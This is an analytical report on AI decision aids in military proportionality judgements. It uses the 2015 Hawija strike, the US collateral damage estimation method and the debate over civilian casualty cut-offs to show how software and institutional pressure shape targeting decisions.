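# AI decision aids for proportionality and civilian harm under institutional pressure

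## What is a proportionality decision, and what do AI tools contribute to it?

Proportionality is a rule of the law of war, also called international humanitarian law. It forbids an attack on a military target when the attacker expects civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. A commander has to apply the rule before each planned strike, and staff use decision aids to prepare for that decision. A decision aid is software, with or without AI, that provides information or recommendations for a targeting decision that a person formally makes. Older aids calculate the damage a given bomb would do to a given building. Newer ones use machine learning to find objects in drone footage, rank people as possible targets, estimate how many people are inside a house, or summarize intelligence reports.

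### A strike in Hawija

On the night of 2 June 2015 the American-led coalition against Islamic State (ISIS) bombed a car bomb factory in Hawija, northern Iraq. The strike predates current AI tools, but the US military has since released much of its inquiry, so outsiders can follow the decision almost day by day. Most of the dates come from US Army Central's *Informal AR 15-6 Investigation Findings and Recommendations* (2015).

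Staff at the coalition's headquarters started the target file, a US Air Force unit completed it, and American intelligence agencies then vetted it. Based on four human sources, the CIA agreed that the site probably belonged to ISIS, but warned that collateral damage was possible because a residential neighbourhood lay next to it. On 28 May a working group passed the target for further development. A coordination board validated it at 15:00 the next day, and at 18:00 the coalition's commander, whom The Intercept (2022) identified as Lieutenant General James Terry, approved it at a separate board. He also ordered a shortened procedure for adding the target to the strike list. According to an email in the *Index of Exhibits* from CENTCOM, the US military command for the Middle East, the officer who briefed the general recalled him asking how quickly it could be added. The officer believed the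 general wanted an early strike because ISIS relied on car bombs to cause casualties. Two senior air officers gave their approval on 31 May.

Targeteers, the specialists who choose weapons and aim points, produced the collateral damage estimate, which is a prediction, made before a strike, of harm to civilians and civilian objects near a target. For a night strike they put it at zero. They expected the bombs to affect only one neighbouring structure, a shed. The estimate had to be low because the campaign's casualty cut-off, the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs approval from a higher authority, was also zero. Their chief wrote that they had spent hours "working and reworking this target" to make the estimate "executable", and that this was standard practice in the campaign. They delivered their package on 30 May, a day after the general's approval.

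There is little evidence of legal advice in the Hawija strike. Dutch F-16s flew the mission, and a Dutch officer, the "red card holder", could refuse it on behalf of the Netherlands. A Dutch commission of inquiry later found that this officer had no military lawyer at hand and that the Dutch had no intelligence of their own to check the American file, according to Just Security's *The Netherlands Apologizes for Involvement in Hawija Airstrike* (2025). The unredacted parts of the American chronology mention no legal adviser either, though one may still have taken part.

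The bombs set off the explosives in the factory. The blast damaged structures up to 1,250 feet away and destroyed 25 buildings in the residential area to the north. Just Security puts the toll at 70 or more civilians, while Iraqi and Dutch researchers cited by The Intercept counted at least 85. The US Army's investigating officer thought civilian casualties were probable but still found the strike lawful.

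### The rules

The standard text of the proportionality rule is Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It prohibits an attack that may be expected to kill or injure civilians, or damage civilian objects, to a degree "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".

Article 57 requires the people who plan or decide upon an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must choose weapons and methods that avoid civilian harm, or at least minimise it. They must not launch an attack if they expect excessive civilian harm, and must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the harm would be excessive. They must warn civilians unless circumstances do not permit it. Where several targets offer a similar military advantage, they must choose the one that endangers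 civilians least.

Most of these duties are precautions, and they apply even when the expected harm is proportionate. A commander who expects two civilian deaths and a large military gain still breaks the law if using a smaller bomb or attacking later was feasible and would have spared both people.

By June 2025, 175 states had ratified the Protocol, according to Wikiwand's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States and Iran signed it but never ratified it, and Israel did not sign. The proportionality rule still binds all three as customary law. The American officer who investigated Hawija took the treaty's formula from a US military law deskbook and applied it.

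The words "expected" and "anticipated" refer to the moment of decision. Lawyers ask what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information reasonably available then, so the number of civilians killed does not by itself determine whether the attack was lawful. In Mosul in 2017, an American bomb aimed at two ISIS snipers ignited explosives that ISIS had placed in the same building. The strike killed 101 civilians sheltering below and four more next door. CENTCOM's investigators found that the officer who approved it did not know about the civilians and could not have predicted their presence. If they were right, the strike met the proportionality rule despite the 105 deaths. Conversely, a commander who orders the bombing of a full apartment block to kill one low-ranking fighter violates the rule even if the residents left an hour earlier without the commander's knowledge, or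 if the bomb fails to explode, as one did at Hawija.

The duty to verify limits how far a commander can use ignorance as an excuse. In March 2016 a Dutch aircraft hit a building at the University of Mosul seven weeks after American staff had last updated the intelligence and the collateral damage estimate. The ISIS members had apparently left, and the strike killed seven civilians from two families who were moving out. Just Security's *The Netherlands Sets New Path for Investigating Evidence of Civilian Harm* reports that coalition rules permitted an even longer gap. The argument about a strike like this is mainly over what someone could feasibly have checked, and less over what the commander knew.

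Civilian harm is "excessive" when it is too great relative to the expected military advantage, and the two have no common unit. The word does not mean "large", and it does not refer to a ratio of dead civilians to dead fighters. At Hawija, staff judged that losing the factory would "moderately degrade" the ability of ISIS to make car bombs for attacks in the Tigris valley. The estimate of civilian harm was zero, and almost any advantage is enough to justify a strike expected to harm no civilians, so the general had nothing to weigh. If the estimate had been 70 deaths, the decision would have been hard, because car bombs also kill many people, and reasonable commanders might have disagreed.

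The case therefore depends mainly on the estimate of zero. The investigating officer defended it on two grounds. First, the American estimation method leaves out secondary explosions because nobody can measure or predict them consistently. Second, thirteen other recent strikes on similar bomb factories had caused no collateral damage that pointed to a disaster of this size. The thirteen strikes are real evidence, but the appeal to the method is much weaker. The law concerns what the commander should have expected, all things considered, and a calculation that omits secondary explosions is of little use for predicting the harm from bombing a building full of explosives. Under the US instruction on the method, commanders were supposed to keep the additional risk in mind. The investigating officer also recommended that planners assume such attacks will cause secondary explosions. The chief of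 targets, who called the estimate "perfectly accurate", also wrote that one "might have reasonably concluded" from the intelligence that civilians could be hurt.

### Three questions, and the tools for each

US doctrine organises this work as a joint targeting cycle with six phases: setting objectives, developing and prioritising targets, analysing which weapons would work, assigning forces, carrying out the mission and assessing the result (Joint Chiefs of Staff, *Joint Publication 3-60*, 2018). In practice, the phases overlap and repeat. In *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), the legal scholar Jessica Dorsey finds that AI aids are used mainly in target development, weapons analysis and execution. She places the commander's proportionality judgement in the force assignment phase, after much of the software has been used.

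A decision aid can bear on three separate questions. One is whether the target is lawful. Image-recognition software like that of Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for automated analysis of drone footage, helps answer this by marking vehicles, buildings and other objects of interest. Other software scores people by how closely their data resemble those of known fighters, and turns the scores into lists of names. The Protocol requires attackers, in case of doubt, to treat a person as a civilian and to presume that a house or school is not in military use. A score does not determine how much doubt should rule out an attack, so somebody has to choose that threshold.

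Misidentification, which means attacking civilians or a civilian object in the belief that they are a lawful target, also makes the later steps unreliable. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, a strike that early reports attributed to the United States killed more than 160 civilians, most of them children, at an Iranian girls' school. Just Security reports early indications that old maps showed the school as part of a nearby military site. When planners mistake a civilian building for a military one, an estimate of harm around the target omits the civilians inside it.

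Planners next estimate how many civilians the strike will harm. Occupancy estimates draw on census figures, phone signals or imagery to predict who will be in a building at a given hour. Weapon-effects models predict how far blast and fragments will reach, and help planners pick a smaller bomb or a different fuse. Yéelen Geairon's *Deciding under algorithms* describes tools that also project indirect effects. Her example is an electrical substation that supplies both an army and a city. A planner already knows that a blackout would be bad for hospitals, but a model might also show how long it would last, which districts would lose power and which water pumps would stop. Militaries publish little about such tools, and Geairon argues largely by analogy with civilian software for power grids and disaster planning, so her account is better evidence of what is possible than of what militaries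 do now.

A more accurate forecast of civilian harm does not answer the separate question of whether that harm is excessive. Software comes closest to answering it when it compares a casualty estimate with a cut-off and passes the strike along if the estimate is low enough. That comparison determines who has to approve the strike, but a strike below the cut-off can still be disproportionate, because even one expected death could be excessive if the military advantage is trivial.

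Text summaries matter for all three questions because a language model that condenses a target file into one page in effect determines what the commander reads about the target, the civilians and the expected gain. In the Hawija file, the remark about the neighbourhood was one comment from one agency, and a summary that omitted it would still have read well.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation with a mandate under the Geneva Conventions, holds that humans must determine whether the attacks they plan, decide upon or carry out are lawful, and that they remain accountable for that determination. Its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) states that computer outputs "can inform but must not displace" this judgement. The ICRC (2026) has since repeated the point for autonomous weapons. It accepts computerised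 casualty estimates as one source among several, and wants states to build software that detects civilians and alerts forces to their presence. Its position also fits the treaty, since Article 57 addresses the people who plan and decide. In practice, however, a commander can make every legal determination personally and still rely on a machine for all the facts behind it.

### Institutional pressure and advice

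Institutional pressure means the orders, incentives, staffing and deadlines that push people in an organisation towards approving more strikes. It does not require bad faith. All four were present at Hawija. The general ordered an expedited listing. The chief of targets told the investigator that the units requesting strikes typically wanted both the total destruction of a building and a low estimate. The Dutch lacked a lawyer, and the planners had a strike date to meet.

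Drawing on reports about Israeli operations since October 2023, Dorsey and Bo (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* that AI decision-support systems now take part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, and can narrow the human role in decisions with legal weight. They reject the assumption that tools that only advise are harmless because a human will catch their errors.

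Estimates affect proportionality decisions partly through what they show people. At Hawija, the estimate also influenced who looked at the case. American procedure classed a target as sensitive if, among other things, the expected casualties exceeded the cut-off. The chief of targets explained that the factory did not qualify because the method ignored secondary explosions. Nobody had delegated any decision to the software, yet this gap kept the factory out of a category meant for dangerous cases. Machine-learning tools can have similar gaps that are harder to find. Geairon points out that civilians in war depend on improvised repairs and informal supply routes, which rarely appear in databases. She also notes that a model could make harm foreseeable by revealing that a hospital depends on a substation, and a commander who strikes the substation could then hardly claim not to have expected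 the harm to the hospital.

A tool also affects what officers treat as normal. Dorsey warns of anchoring, the tendency to adjust too little from the first number one hears. A commander who starts from an estimate of five may stay near five after new information arrives. If developers train a model on strikes approved under permissive rules, its recommendations will reproduce those rules, and officers who see them every day may stop noticing that somebody chose the rules. These concerns rest more on known human biases than on observation of commanders at work, but the reworking of estimates at Hawija does show a similar habit forming without any AI.

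Finally, AI tools affect the pace of planning. Speed is one of their main selling points, but the ICRC fears that a hurried user will become a "human rubber stamp", particularly under stress, when automation bias (relying on a recommendation more than its accuracy warrants) tends to be strongest. Dorsey describes target lists so long that staff skip verification steps. If software cuts an hour of analysis to a minute, staff could use the time saved to check whether families have moved into the building, but under institutional pressure they are more likely to move on to the next target.

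## How is civilian harm estimated before a strike?

The planners at Hawija reached their estimate of zero by following a written procedure that every American command has to use. Two editions of the procedure, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology*, are public. The American Civil Liberties Union published the 2009 edition, and the Pentagon released the 2015 edition. The Hawija staff used an edition from October 2012. The current edition, CJCSI 3160.01E, dates from July 2024, so some details of the 2015 method may have changed.

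Analysts first draw a circle around the target, wide enough to cover the effects of almost any weapon, and look for civilian buildings and gathering places inside it. If they find any, they consider more restricted ways of attacking, each with a smaller circle, until the circle contains none or they run out of options. In most cases, they count people only if they run out of options. Many strikes therefore go ahead with a "low" estimate and no casualty figure.

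### The no-strike list

Much of the work of estimating civilian harm happens before anyone proposes a target. Each regional command keeps a no-strike list of places that its forces may not attack. The list has two categories. The more sensitive one includes hospitals, schools, embassies, places of worship, refugee camps, prisons, dams, plants that could release toxic chemicals, and facilities that support astronauts. The other covers homes, markets, stadiums, power and water utilities, and food stores.

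The military's target database gives every facility a numeric code for its function, with separate codes for places such as mosques and nursery schools. Staff draft the list of protected sites by searching for the protected codes, and can then display the results as a map layer. A wrong code or location in the database therefore puts a wrong entry on the list or leaves a site off it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff tell analysts to look for inaccurate city-centre coordinates, duplicate names and wrong function codes. If a site is at risk, commands may add it before verifying it. They must also expect outsiders to provide information by phone, fax, e-mail or personal visit.

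A site can lose its protection if the enemy uses it for military purposes. Staff then add a second, "hostile" code to its record, remove it from the no-strike list and place it on a target list. Under the 2009 edition, the civilian code stayed in the database, and only the regional commander or a designated representative could approve the change, except when the target was urgent or troops were under fire.

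Analysts must also search recent imagery for buildings that are not on the list, and may ignore one only if it is clearly uninhabitable, like an animal pen or a house without a roof. The imagery should be no more than 90 days old, or 180 days if a commander grants a waiver because nothing suggests that the area has changed. The seven-week gap before the University of Mosul strike would fall well within that limit. Ninety days is a long time in a war that displaces people, because a family can move into an empty house without changing anything visible from above.

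### Five questions and five levels

The method asks five questions about any target:

1. Has someone positively identified it?
2. Are there civilians, protected objects or environmental hazards within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Would another weapon or method of attack reduce the harm and still accomplish the mission?
4. If not, how many civilian casualties will the attack probably cause?
5. Would the harm be excessive relative to the military advantage, and does a higher commander need to decide?

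Both editions contain a note that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentification, so the first question may matter more than the calculations that follow. In 2015, the Joint Chiefs reworded that question to make clear that identification was not mainly the collateral damage analyst's job. The analyst confirms that someone has identified the target, and stops if no one has.

The fifth question combines a legal judgement with an administrative one, which is whether the decision has to go to a higher commander. Both editions repeat only the administrative part when they describe the last level of analysis, so a busy staff can easily treat the comparison with the casualty cut-off as the whole answer.

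Five levels of analysis put the questions into practice. For bombs and guided weapons they work roughly as follows.

| Level | Assumed weapon | Condition for a "low" result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost any conventional weapon in the US inventory | No civilian object inside the widest circle |
| 2 | Guided weapons as a class | No civilian object inside the circle for that class |
| 3 | A particular warhead and fuze setting | No civilian object inside that warhead's circle |
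| 4 | A warhead that explodes underground or inside the target | No civilian building close enough for significant blast damage |
| 5 | The weapon chosen earlier | Casualty estimate no higher than the cut-off |

A low result at level 1 lets the commander use nearly any weapon, while a low result at level 4 comes with conditions, usually a specified warhead and a delayed fuze. Because these restrictions can make the mission harder, assessment starts with the least restrictive level.

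Some targets need a casualty estimate even if a smaller circle around them would be empty. These include dual-use facilities, which serve both military and civilian purposes, and places where the enemy holds civilians as human shields. Targets that could release toxic material or cause a flood also need an estimate, and specialist agencies model how the plume or flood would spread.

At the first four levels, "low" means that the circle contains nothing civilian, but at level 5 it means only that the casualty estimate does not exceed the cut-off. A strike expected to cause four casualties is "5 Low" under a cut-off of five and "5 High" under a cut-off of three, although the danger to the people nearby is the same.

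### Weapon, fuze, angle and time

The circle's size depends on the reach of the warhead's effects and on how far the weapon might land from the target. Analysts estimate this possible miss distance from two errors. The delivery error is the radius around the aim point within which 90 percent of weapons should land, and the target location error reflects uncertainty about where the target is. The combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares, so hypothetical errors of 4 and 3 metres give a total of 5 metres.

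A smaller or more accurate weapon shrinks the circle. The method also recognises five techniques for reducing harm with a given weapon:

- A delayed fuze lets the bomb bury itself or enter the target building before it explodes. The ground or the walls absorb fragments, though a buried bomb throws debris out of its crater.
- A proximity fuze sets off the warhead in the air. This is easier on buildings but more dangerous for anyone outdoors.
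- The direction of attack matters because most of the lethal effects occur ahead of the warhead. Planners can choose an approach that points them away from civilians.
- Walls, other buildings and dense vegetation can shield civilians from the explosion.
- Planners can move the aim point away from a neighbouring building, provided the bomb still does its job.

Analysts begin to account for timing at level 5, where they make separate estimates for day, night and special events such as religious holidays. If only the daytime estimate exceeds the cut-off, they can mark the target "Night attack only" and record a low result.

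Reworking a target is a normal part of the procedure, because the analyst must discuss other options with the weapons specialist when an estimate is undesirably high. Using a smaller bomb lowers the estimate by reducing the danger to civilians, but a more favourable assumption about the neighbouring walls lowers the estimate without making the strike any safer. The chief of targets' remark about hours of "working and reworking" at Hawija could refer to either kind of change.

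The method leaves some choices to the analyst. When nearby buildings differ in strength, for example, the analyst may base the estimate on the nearest or the weakest one, or assess each separately. The Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge that assuming a weaker building can produce a higher casualty estimate. They require analysts to be consistent and to tell the commander about their assumptions.

Some rules also loosened between the two editions. In 2009, a level 4 result for a guided bomb required a stated direction of attack, but by 2015 this was only recommended.

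### What "less than 10 percent" means

At levels 1 to 3, the edge of the circle marks the distance at which a person has a less than 10 percent chance of a serious wound. The 2015 edition specifies that this person is standing unprotected on open, rolling terrain in a "summer-weight uniform". The equivalent 2009 passage referred to serious or lethal wounds.

The percentage applies to one person in one place. It is not the probability that the strike will hurt a civilian, and it does not mean the estimate is right nine times out of ten. Suppose 20 people are standing just outside the circle and each has a 5 percent risk of a serious wound. On average, one will be seriously wounded. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one person is seriously wounded is about 64 percent. The analyst would still record a low result, with no casualty estimate, because nobody is inside the circle.

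The 5 percent figure is invented, and the real risk at the edge may be smaller because the weapons tables round distances up and, for guided weapons, assume the least accurate guidance system that the warhead can use. These safety margins mainly protect against small errors in where a weapon lands, and they don't help when planners have chosen the wrong building.

Level 4 uses a different standard, based on whether blast will damage the buildings that civilians are assumed to be in. People indoors are hurt mainly when a structure collapses or debris hits them. The 2015 edition is inconsistent about the limit. One passage limits the extent of damage, to less than 1 percent "fractional structural damage", while another limits the probability of such damage to less than 1 percent. The Joint Chiefs also concede that nobody had characterised the effects of debris thrown by blast, although combat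 experience had shown it to be a significant hazard.

### The casualty estimate

If civilians or civilian buildings remain inside the circle, analysts fill in a worksheet. For each site they calculate:

**Casualty estimate = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor**

The affected floor area is the site's length times its width, times the number of floors, times the fraction of the site inside the circle, which analysts estimate in steps of 5 percent. They add up the results for all sites, include any human shields they could not protect and any casualties from toxic releases or flooding, and round the total up to a whole number. "Casualties" here means people injured or killed.

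The density figures come from tables that Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre, produces for different countries and regions. The tables distinguish schools, restaurants, apartment blocks and several classes of housing, with columns for day, night and special events. The figures reflect how many people such places usually hold. Better figures from local intelligence can replace them.

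The casualty factor is either 1.0 or 0.25. It is 1.0 for outdoor sites and dual-use targets. For other buildings, analysts divide the circle at half its radius. A building that reaches the inner part gets 1.0, and one that touches only the outer part gets 0.25. The Joint Staff briefing *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009) illustrates this with a bridge as the target and a football stadium, a restaurant and a garage nearby. The stadium gets 1.0 because the people in it are outdoors.

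In an invented example, a house has 400 square metres of floor and normally holds 0.02 people per square metre, or eight people. In the worksheet's units, this is about 4,300 square feet at 1.86 people per 1,000 square feet. Half of the house lies inside the circle, so four people are in the affected part. If displaced families moving in has tripled the density, twelve people are in that part.

| | House reaches the inner half (factor 1.0) | House touches only the outer half (factor 0.25) |
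|---|---|---|
| Normal occupancy | 4 casualties | 1 casualty |
| Occupancy tripled | 12 casualties | 3 casualties |

If the population density entered is a third of the true figure, the estimate will also be a third of what it should be, however good the weapons data are. The formula has no check that would reveal the displaced families, so somebody has to notice them and enter a new density.

If nobody knows how many people use a tent, the analyst applies the density for poor rural housing. This is better than treating the tent as empty, but that figure could be far too low for a crowded camp.

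The casualty factor can change sharply over a short distance. Suppose the circle has a radius of 40 metres. The factor is 1.0 if the nearest corner of the house is 19 metres from the aim point, and 0.25 if it is 21 metres away. Moving the aim point by two metres would cut the estimate from four to one, although the real danger would hardly change. The Joint Chiefs know about this effect, since their list of training tasks includes explaining how moving the aim point can affect the casualty factor. With a cut-off anywhere between one and three, the same two-metre move would change the result from high to low.

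Estimates are rounded up, so even a small fraction of an expected casualty counts as one. An estimate of zero therefore requires that planners expect nobody to be in the affected area, or that something shield anyone who is there. The estimate of zero at Hawija implies that the planners expected nobody to be harmed in the shed at night.

Changes in the rules can alter the estimate even when the facts stay the same. If a large power station had 40 civilian workers spread evenly through it, with a quarter of them inside the weapon's circle, analysts would count all 40 under the 2009 rules for dual-use targets but only ten under the 2015 rules. The newer figure may well be more realistic for a very large site, but strikes would appear safer in the later period when only the counting had changed.

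The commander receives the result as a short line with the level, the weapon, any restrictions and the estimated number of casualties. The worksheet has no column for a margin of error. The Joint Chiefs of Staff insist that nobody should present the figure as a precise "casualty count", and they require staff to explain the uncertainties, on a graphic or aloud. How well the commander understands those uncertainties therefore depends a good deal on the briefing.

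### What the method leaves out

The 2015 edition describes the method as conservative. That is a fair description of some of its parts, such as rounding up. The exclusions mostly push the other way:

- The method assumes that weapons work as designed. It does not account for malfunctions, unknown delivery errors or changes that a pilot or operator makes to the planned attack.
- It does not count people whose presence planners cannot predict, such as pedestrians and passengers in passing cars. Analysts should include crowds that they can foresee, for example at a football match or in rush-hour traffic.
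- It leaves out secondary explosions, as at Hawija. This exclusion is missing from the 2009 list and appears in the 2015 one, so it presumably entered with the 2012 edition that the Hawija staff used.
- Weapons effects vary with the ground. On flat, open terrain the danger can extend significantly farther than the published tables indicate.
- Cluster munitions and extended-range artillery have no values beyond level 3, because their errors or unexploded remnants make the finer analysis unsuitable.
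- The method does not cover nuclear weapons. Cyber operations had no joint method of estimation either.
- Direct-fire weapons, such as tank guns and aircraft cannon, need no formal estimate. The 2009 exemption covered aircraft weapons below 105 millimetres, and the 2015 edition extended it to 105 millimetres itself. The law of war still applies to all of them.

The estimate covers only some indirect harm. It can include deaths from a chemical release or a burst dam, but the worksheet has no term for patients who die after a power cut. A civilian power line that planners cannot protect produces a "5 Low" result if nothing else is at risk. Geairon's example, a substation that supplies a hospital, would therefore need a separate analysis.

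The procedure can be much shorter when a target may soon disappear. A forward observer, an air controller or the aircrew can make a "field" estimate, usually by voice. The Joint Chiefs call this a degraded form of estimation that can increase risk. A field estimate normally excludes level 4, and the approval chain should include a certified analyst. The method does not limit a commander's right to respond in self-defence, including when troops are under fire. It also should not be the sole reason to delay an attack on a lawful target.

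Some of these omissions are reasonable. Nobody can forecast every passing car, and a method that tried would probably produce numbers without much meaning. Omissions become a problem when they leave out the main danger, as happened at Hawija.

### Analysts and their software

The people who make formal estimates have special training, but not much. The course the Joint Staff outlined in 2009 took 40 hours, including eight for practical exercises and four each for casualty estimation, a software tool and the examination. By 2015, students had to pass two examinations, one on applying the method and one on policy. They then had to show their unit that they could produce accurate results under a certified analyst's supervision. Anyone who made no estimates for twelve months had to recertify.

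Software has long supported this work. The 2009 edition authorised two tools, the Joint Automated Deep Operations Coordination System (JADOCS) and the Fast Assessment Strike Tool-Collateral Damage. The four hours of software training were for a step-by-step "wizard" in JADOCS. A later program, DCiDE, automated the estimation procedure. Its successor, the Digital Imagery Exploitation Engine (DIEE), combines the estimate with target imagery, coordinates and weapon selection.

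Programs of this kind mainly save time and prevent errors in measurement and arithmetic. Someone still has to enter the building's function, population density and wall type. If the density table lists eight people for a house that holds 24, the software's estimate will be wrong, just as an analyst's manual estimate would be.

Shielding is an exception, because software can change the estimate itself. By 2015, analysts could use approved tools to model how surrounding features block a weapon's effects and adjust the casualty estimate accordingly. The Joint Chiefs warned that ordinary line-of-sight software might get this wrong, so a technical group for munitions has to accredit the tools. Accreditation concerns the physics of the weapon, not whether past casualty estimates matched the number of people hurt, and the 2015 edition gives no error rate for those estimates.

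Machine learning could improve the inputs that older software accepts without checking. A model might spot new tents in satellite images, infer wall strength from building type, or update expected occupancy from phone signals. Population density is the most promising input to improve, because the whole estimate scales with it and the standard tables are weakest when people have fled their homes. But missing data could look like an absence of people, so an estimate could omit a family whose phones are off, or who have none, while appearing more exact than the old table.

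Developers could test such a model against the estimates of trained analysts, but a perfect score would only show that it reproduces the method, including the jump at the half-radius. They could compare its occupancy figures with a census, but a census would be a poor guide to a city's population after mass displacement. A test on real strikes would need a record of the prediction and a reliable count of who was in the building when the bomb fell. Even then the sample would be skewed, because commanders mostly carry out strikes with acceptable estimates, and nobody learns how many people the others would have hurt.

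## Why do militaries set a number for acceptable civilian deaths?

For about fifteen years, American headquarters usually treated an estimate of civilian casualties as acceptable if it did not exceed a set cut-off. The law of war contains no such figure, so senior commanders and political leaders chose one for each campaign, and often for each kind of target, to settle who could approve a strike. Officers first wanted the number because it would make some strikes easier to approve, though human rights advocates later defended it because it made other strikes harder to approve.

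### From Mullah Omar to zero

Peter Gersten, a retired US Air Force officer, described the origin of the cut-off in a 2021 article in Defense Daily, a trade publication. Before September 2001, he said, proportionality was largely a judgement call for the senior commander, and sometimes for a pilot or tank crew. Armed drones changed that because their video let people far from the battlefield watch a target for long enough that lawyers had time to object.

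On 7 October 2001, the first day of the war in Afghanistan, a Predator drone found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar leaving his house in Kandahar. Gersten, then a major, headed the Predator operations cell. By his account, Lieutenant General Chuck Wald tried to order a strike, but a lawyer at CENTCOM's headquarters in Florida objected that the four people around Omar were civilians. Gersten answered that they were bodyguards and that his team had watched Omar for three days. The lawyer replied that Gersten could not prove it. Omar drove away, and the Americans never caught him.

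Several months later, CENTCOM held a conference to set casualty limits in advance. In Gersten's example, if the limit was six and four people were near the target, the commander could go ahead and the lawyers would have to stand down. The dispute in October had been about who the four people were. A limit of six would have ended it, since the strike could have gone ahead even if all four were civilians. There was a good case that killing the Taliban's leader justified that risk, but the limit would have allowed the strike without anyone having to make that case. Gersten was recalling events twenty years later and clearly resented the lawyers' role, so his account of their motives deserves some caution.

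The limit for the 2003 invasion of Iraq was 30. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) gives the same figure, and 35 for Afghanistan in 2008, citing Gregory McNeal's 2014 synthesis of leaked documents and testimony. Other accounts give 29 for Iraq and one for Afghanistan. Most of these figures are compatible.

| Campaign | Reported cut-off | How the figures fit together |
|---|---|---|
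| Iraq, 2003 | 30 or 29 | If 30 expected casualties sent a strike to a higher authority, 29 was the most a commander could accept without asking |
| Afghanistan, 2008 | 35 | This value applied to strikes in urban areas |
| Afghanistan, 2009 | 1 | This was a later and much stricter rule |
| Islamic State, until late 2016 | 0 for most targets | Important targets could have higher values |

Sources disagree about when the cut-off began. Some date it to 2011, and Defense Daily reports that the term "non-combatant casualty cut-off value" came into general use around then. The practice is older, since the Joint Chiefs' 2009 method already compared casualty estimates with a cut-off.

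A single figure for a whole campaign can mislead, because it normally describes the default for an ordinary target. Gersten, who was deputy commander for operations against Islamic State, said the number of acceptable civilian deaths was typically zero for a strike on a low-level commander and 30 for one on Osama bin Laden. Even when the default was zero, a strike expected to harm civilians could go ahead if superiors approved a higher number. Gersten sometimes asked for 14 or 15, and he recalled that his superiors always agreed.

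The Obama administration relaxed the rules at the end of 2016. In 2018 the Pentagon removed cut-offs from its doctrine, and a spokesman later said it had not found them "either effective or useful". He offered no data. Analysts continued to estimate casualties, but the estimation method no longer set a number at which a strike had to go to a higher commander. In 2021, officials and outside advocates were still discussing whether a new policy on civilian harm should restore the numbers or use some non-numerical test. Commanders can still write a limit into the rules of engagement for a particular campaign, and those rules are usually secret.

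### A rule about who decides

A strike above the cut-off needed approval from a higher authority. Depending on the campaign and the number, that could be the head of the air operations centre, the regional commander, the defense secretary or the president. In the system that McNeal described, a strike above the cut-off went through a procedure called Sensitive Target Approval and Review, and the defense secretary or the president made the decision.

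The cut-off works much like a company's spending limit. A manager who can approve purchases of up to $10,000 may still waste $9,000, and the finance director may have good reasons to approve $50,000. Likewise, a strike below the cut-off can still be disproportionate, and one far above it could be lawful if it stopped a massacre.

People read the number as a legal answer partly because it does reflect a proportionality judgement to some extent. It often depended on the target's importance, which is one side of that judgement. Michel Paradis, a human rights lawyer who teaches at Columbia, gave New Hampshire Public Radio (2023) the example of an al-Qaida member plotting an attack, for whom a military might accept one or two civilian deaths, and bin Laden, for whom it might accept more. A senior official decided in advance roughly how much harm a target of a given rank could justify. But the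 official did not know whether a particular target had already lost his influence, or whether he would be alone on an empty road the next morning.

The number is also much easier to apply than the law. An officer can compare expected deaths with a limit in a second, while deciding whether those deaths would be "excessive" may take hours of discussion. At least by Gersten's account, CENTCOM wanted the number partly so that lawyers would stop asking whether deaths were excessive.

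The comparison also leaves out precautions. Suppose the cut-off is ten civilian deaths, the estimate is six, and a smaller bomb would do the same job with an estimate of two. The law requires the smaller bomb if using it is feasible. The cut-off gives the staff no reason to look for it, because six is already below the limit.

The cut-off also didn't limit the harm from a campaign as a whole. Twenty strikes, each estimated to harm five civilians, would all pass under a cut-off of five. Together they would be expected to harm 100 civilians, without anyone more senior approving any of the strikes. The estimates covered the injured as well as the dead, which made the limits a little stricter than they sound.

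### The argument over the number

Sarah Holewinski, who advised the chairman of the Joint Chiefs on human rights from 2016 to 2018 and later led the Washington office of Human Rights Watch, told Defense Daily that a cut-off provides a "forcing mechanism" for a conversation about civilian casualties. Without one, planners can enter a new war and never discuss how much harm their government is prepared to accept. This argument does not depend on the number being legally correct, because a cut-off of either five or eight would make someone senior look at the more dangerous strikes.

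Chris Woods, the director of Airwars, a British group that investigates civilian harm, said there was strong evidence that civilians fare better when the cut-off is lower, because senior leaders send a clear message by setting a low number. That is plausible, and it fits the timing in Iraq, where the rules loosened in late 2016 and civilian harm rose in the battle for western Mosul. But the fighting had also moved into a dense city where Islamic State was keeping civilians in its positions, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from the looser rules. The 2017 strike on two snipers in Mosul is a poor example of the effect because, even with a cut-off of zero, the officer who approved it would not have known that civilians were in the building.

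David Deptula, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who directed the air operations centre for Afghanistan in 2001, thought a limit of zero was far stricter than the law required. He argued that it backfired by slowing the campaign, which gave Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. He also noted that if the presence of any civilian made an attack illegal, fighters would surround themselves with civilians. Deptula is right about the law, but his claim about delay is harder to assess. That would require estimates of how many people Islamic State killed because the rule postponed strikes, and how many the extra strikes would have killed, and Deptula gave neither. His objection also applies to a very low limit, but would have much less force against a limit of ten.

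Gersten objected to any fixed number because it does not account for the "fog, friction, and timing of warfare", in which a commander may have seconds to decide. In his view, officers spend their careers learning to make such decisions and answer for the results, and a number makes the situation seem more objective than it is. His point about time is reasonable for a fleeting target, but it applies less to a planned strike on a building, like the one at Hawija, where the staff had days.

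Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeting specialist who now advises the Dutch organisation PAX, distrusted the estimates. When he worked on targets in Iraq in 2003, his team used old census figures to estimate how many people were in a building. He argued that a limit on an unreliable estimate serves little purpose, because an overestimate stops a strike that could have gone ahead and an underestimate lets through one that should have been changed. This is an objection to the estimate more than to the cut-off. After 2018 commanders still received estimates from the same method, but had to judge them without an agreed point at which to ask for help. Garlasco's criticism does weaken Holewinski's case, though, because the conversation she wants starts only if the estimate is high enough, and it never started at Hawija, where the estimate was zero.

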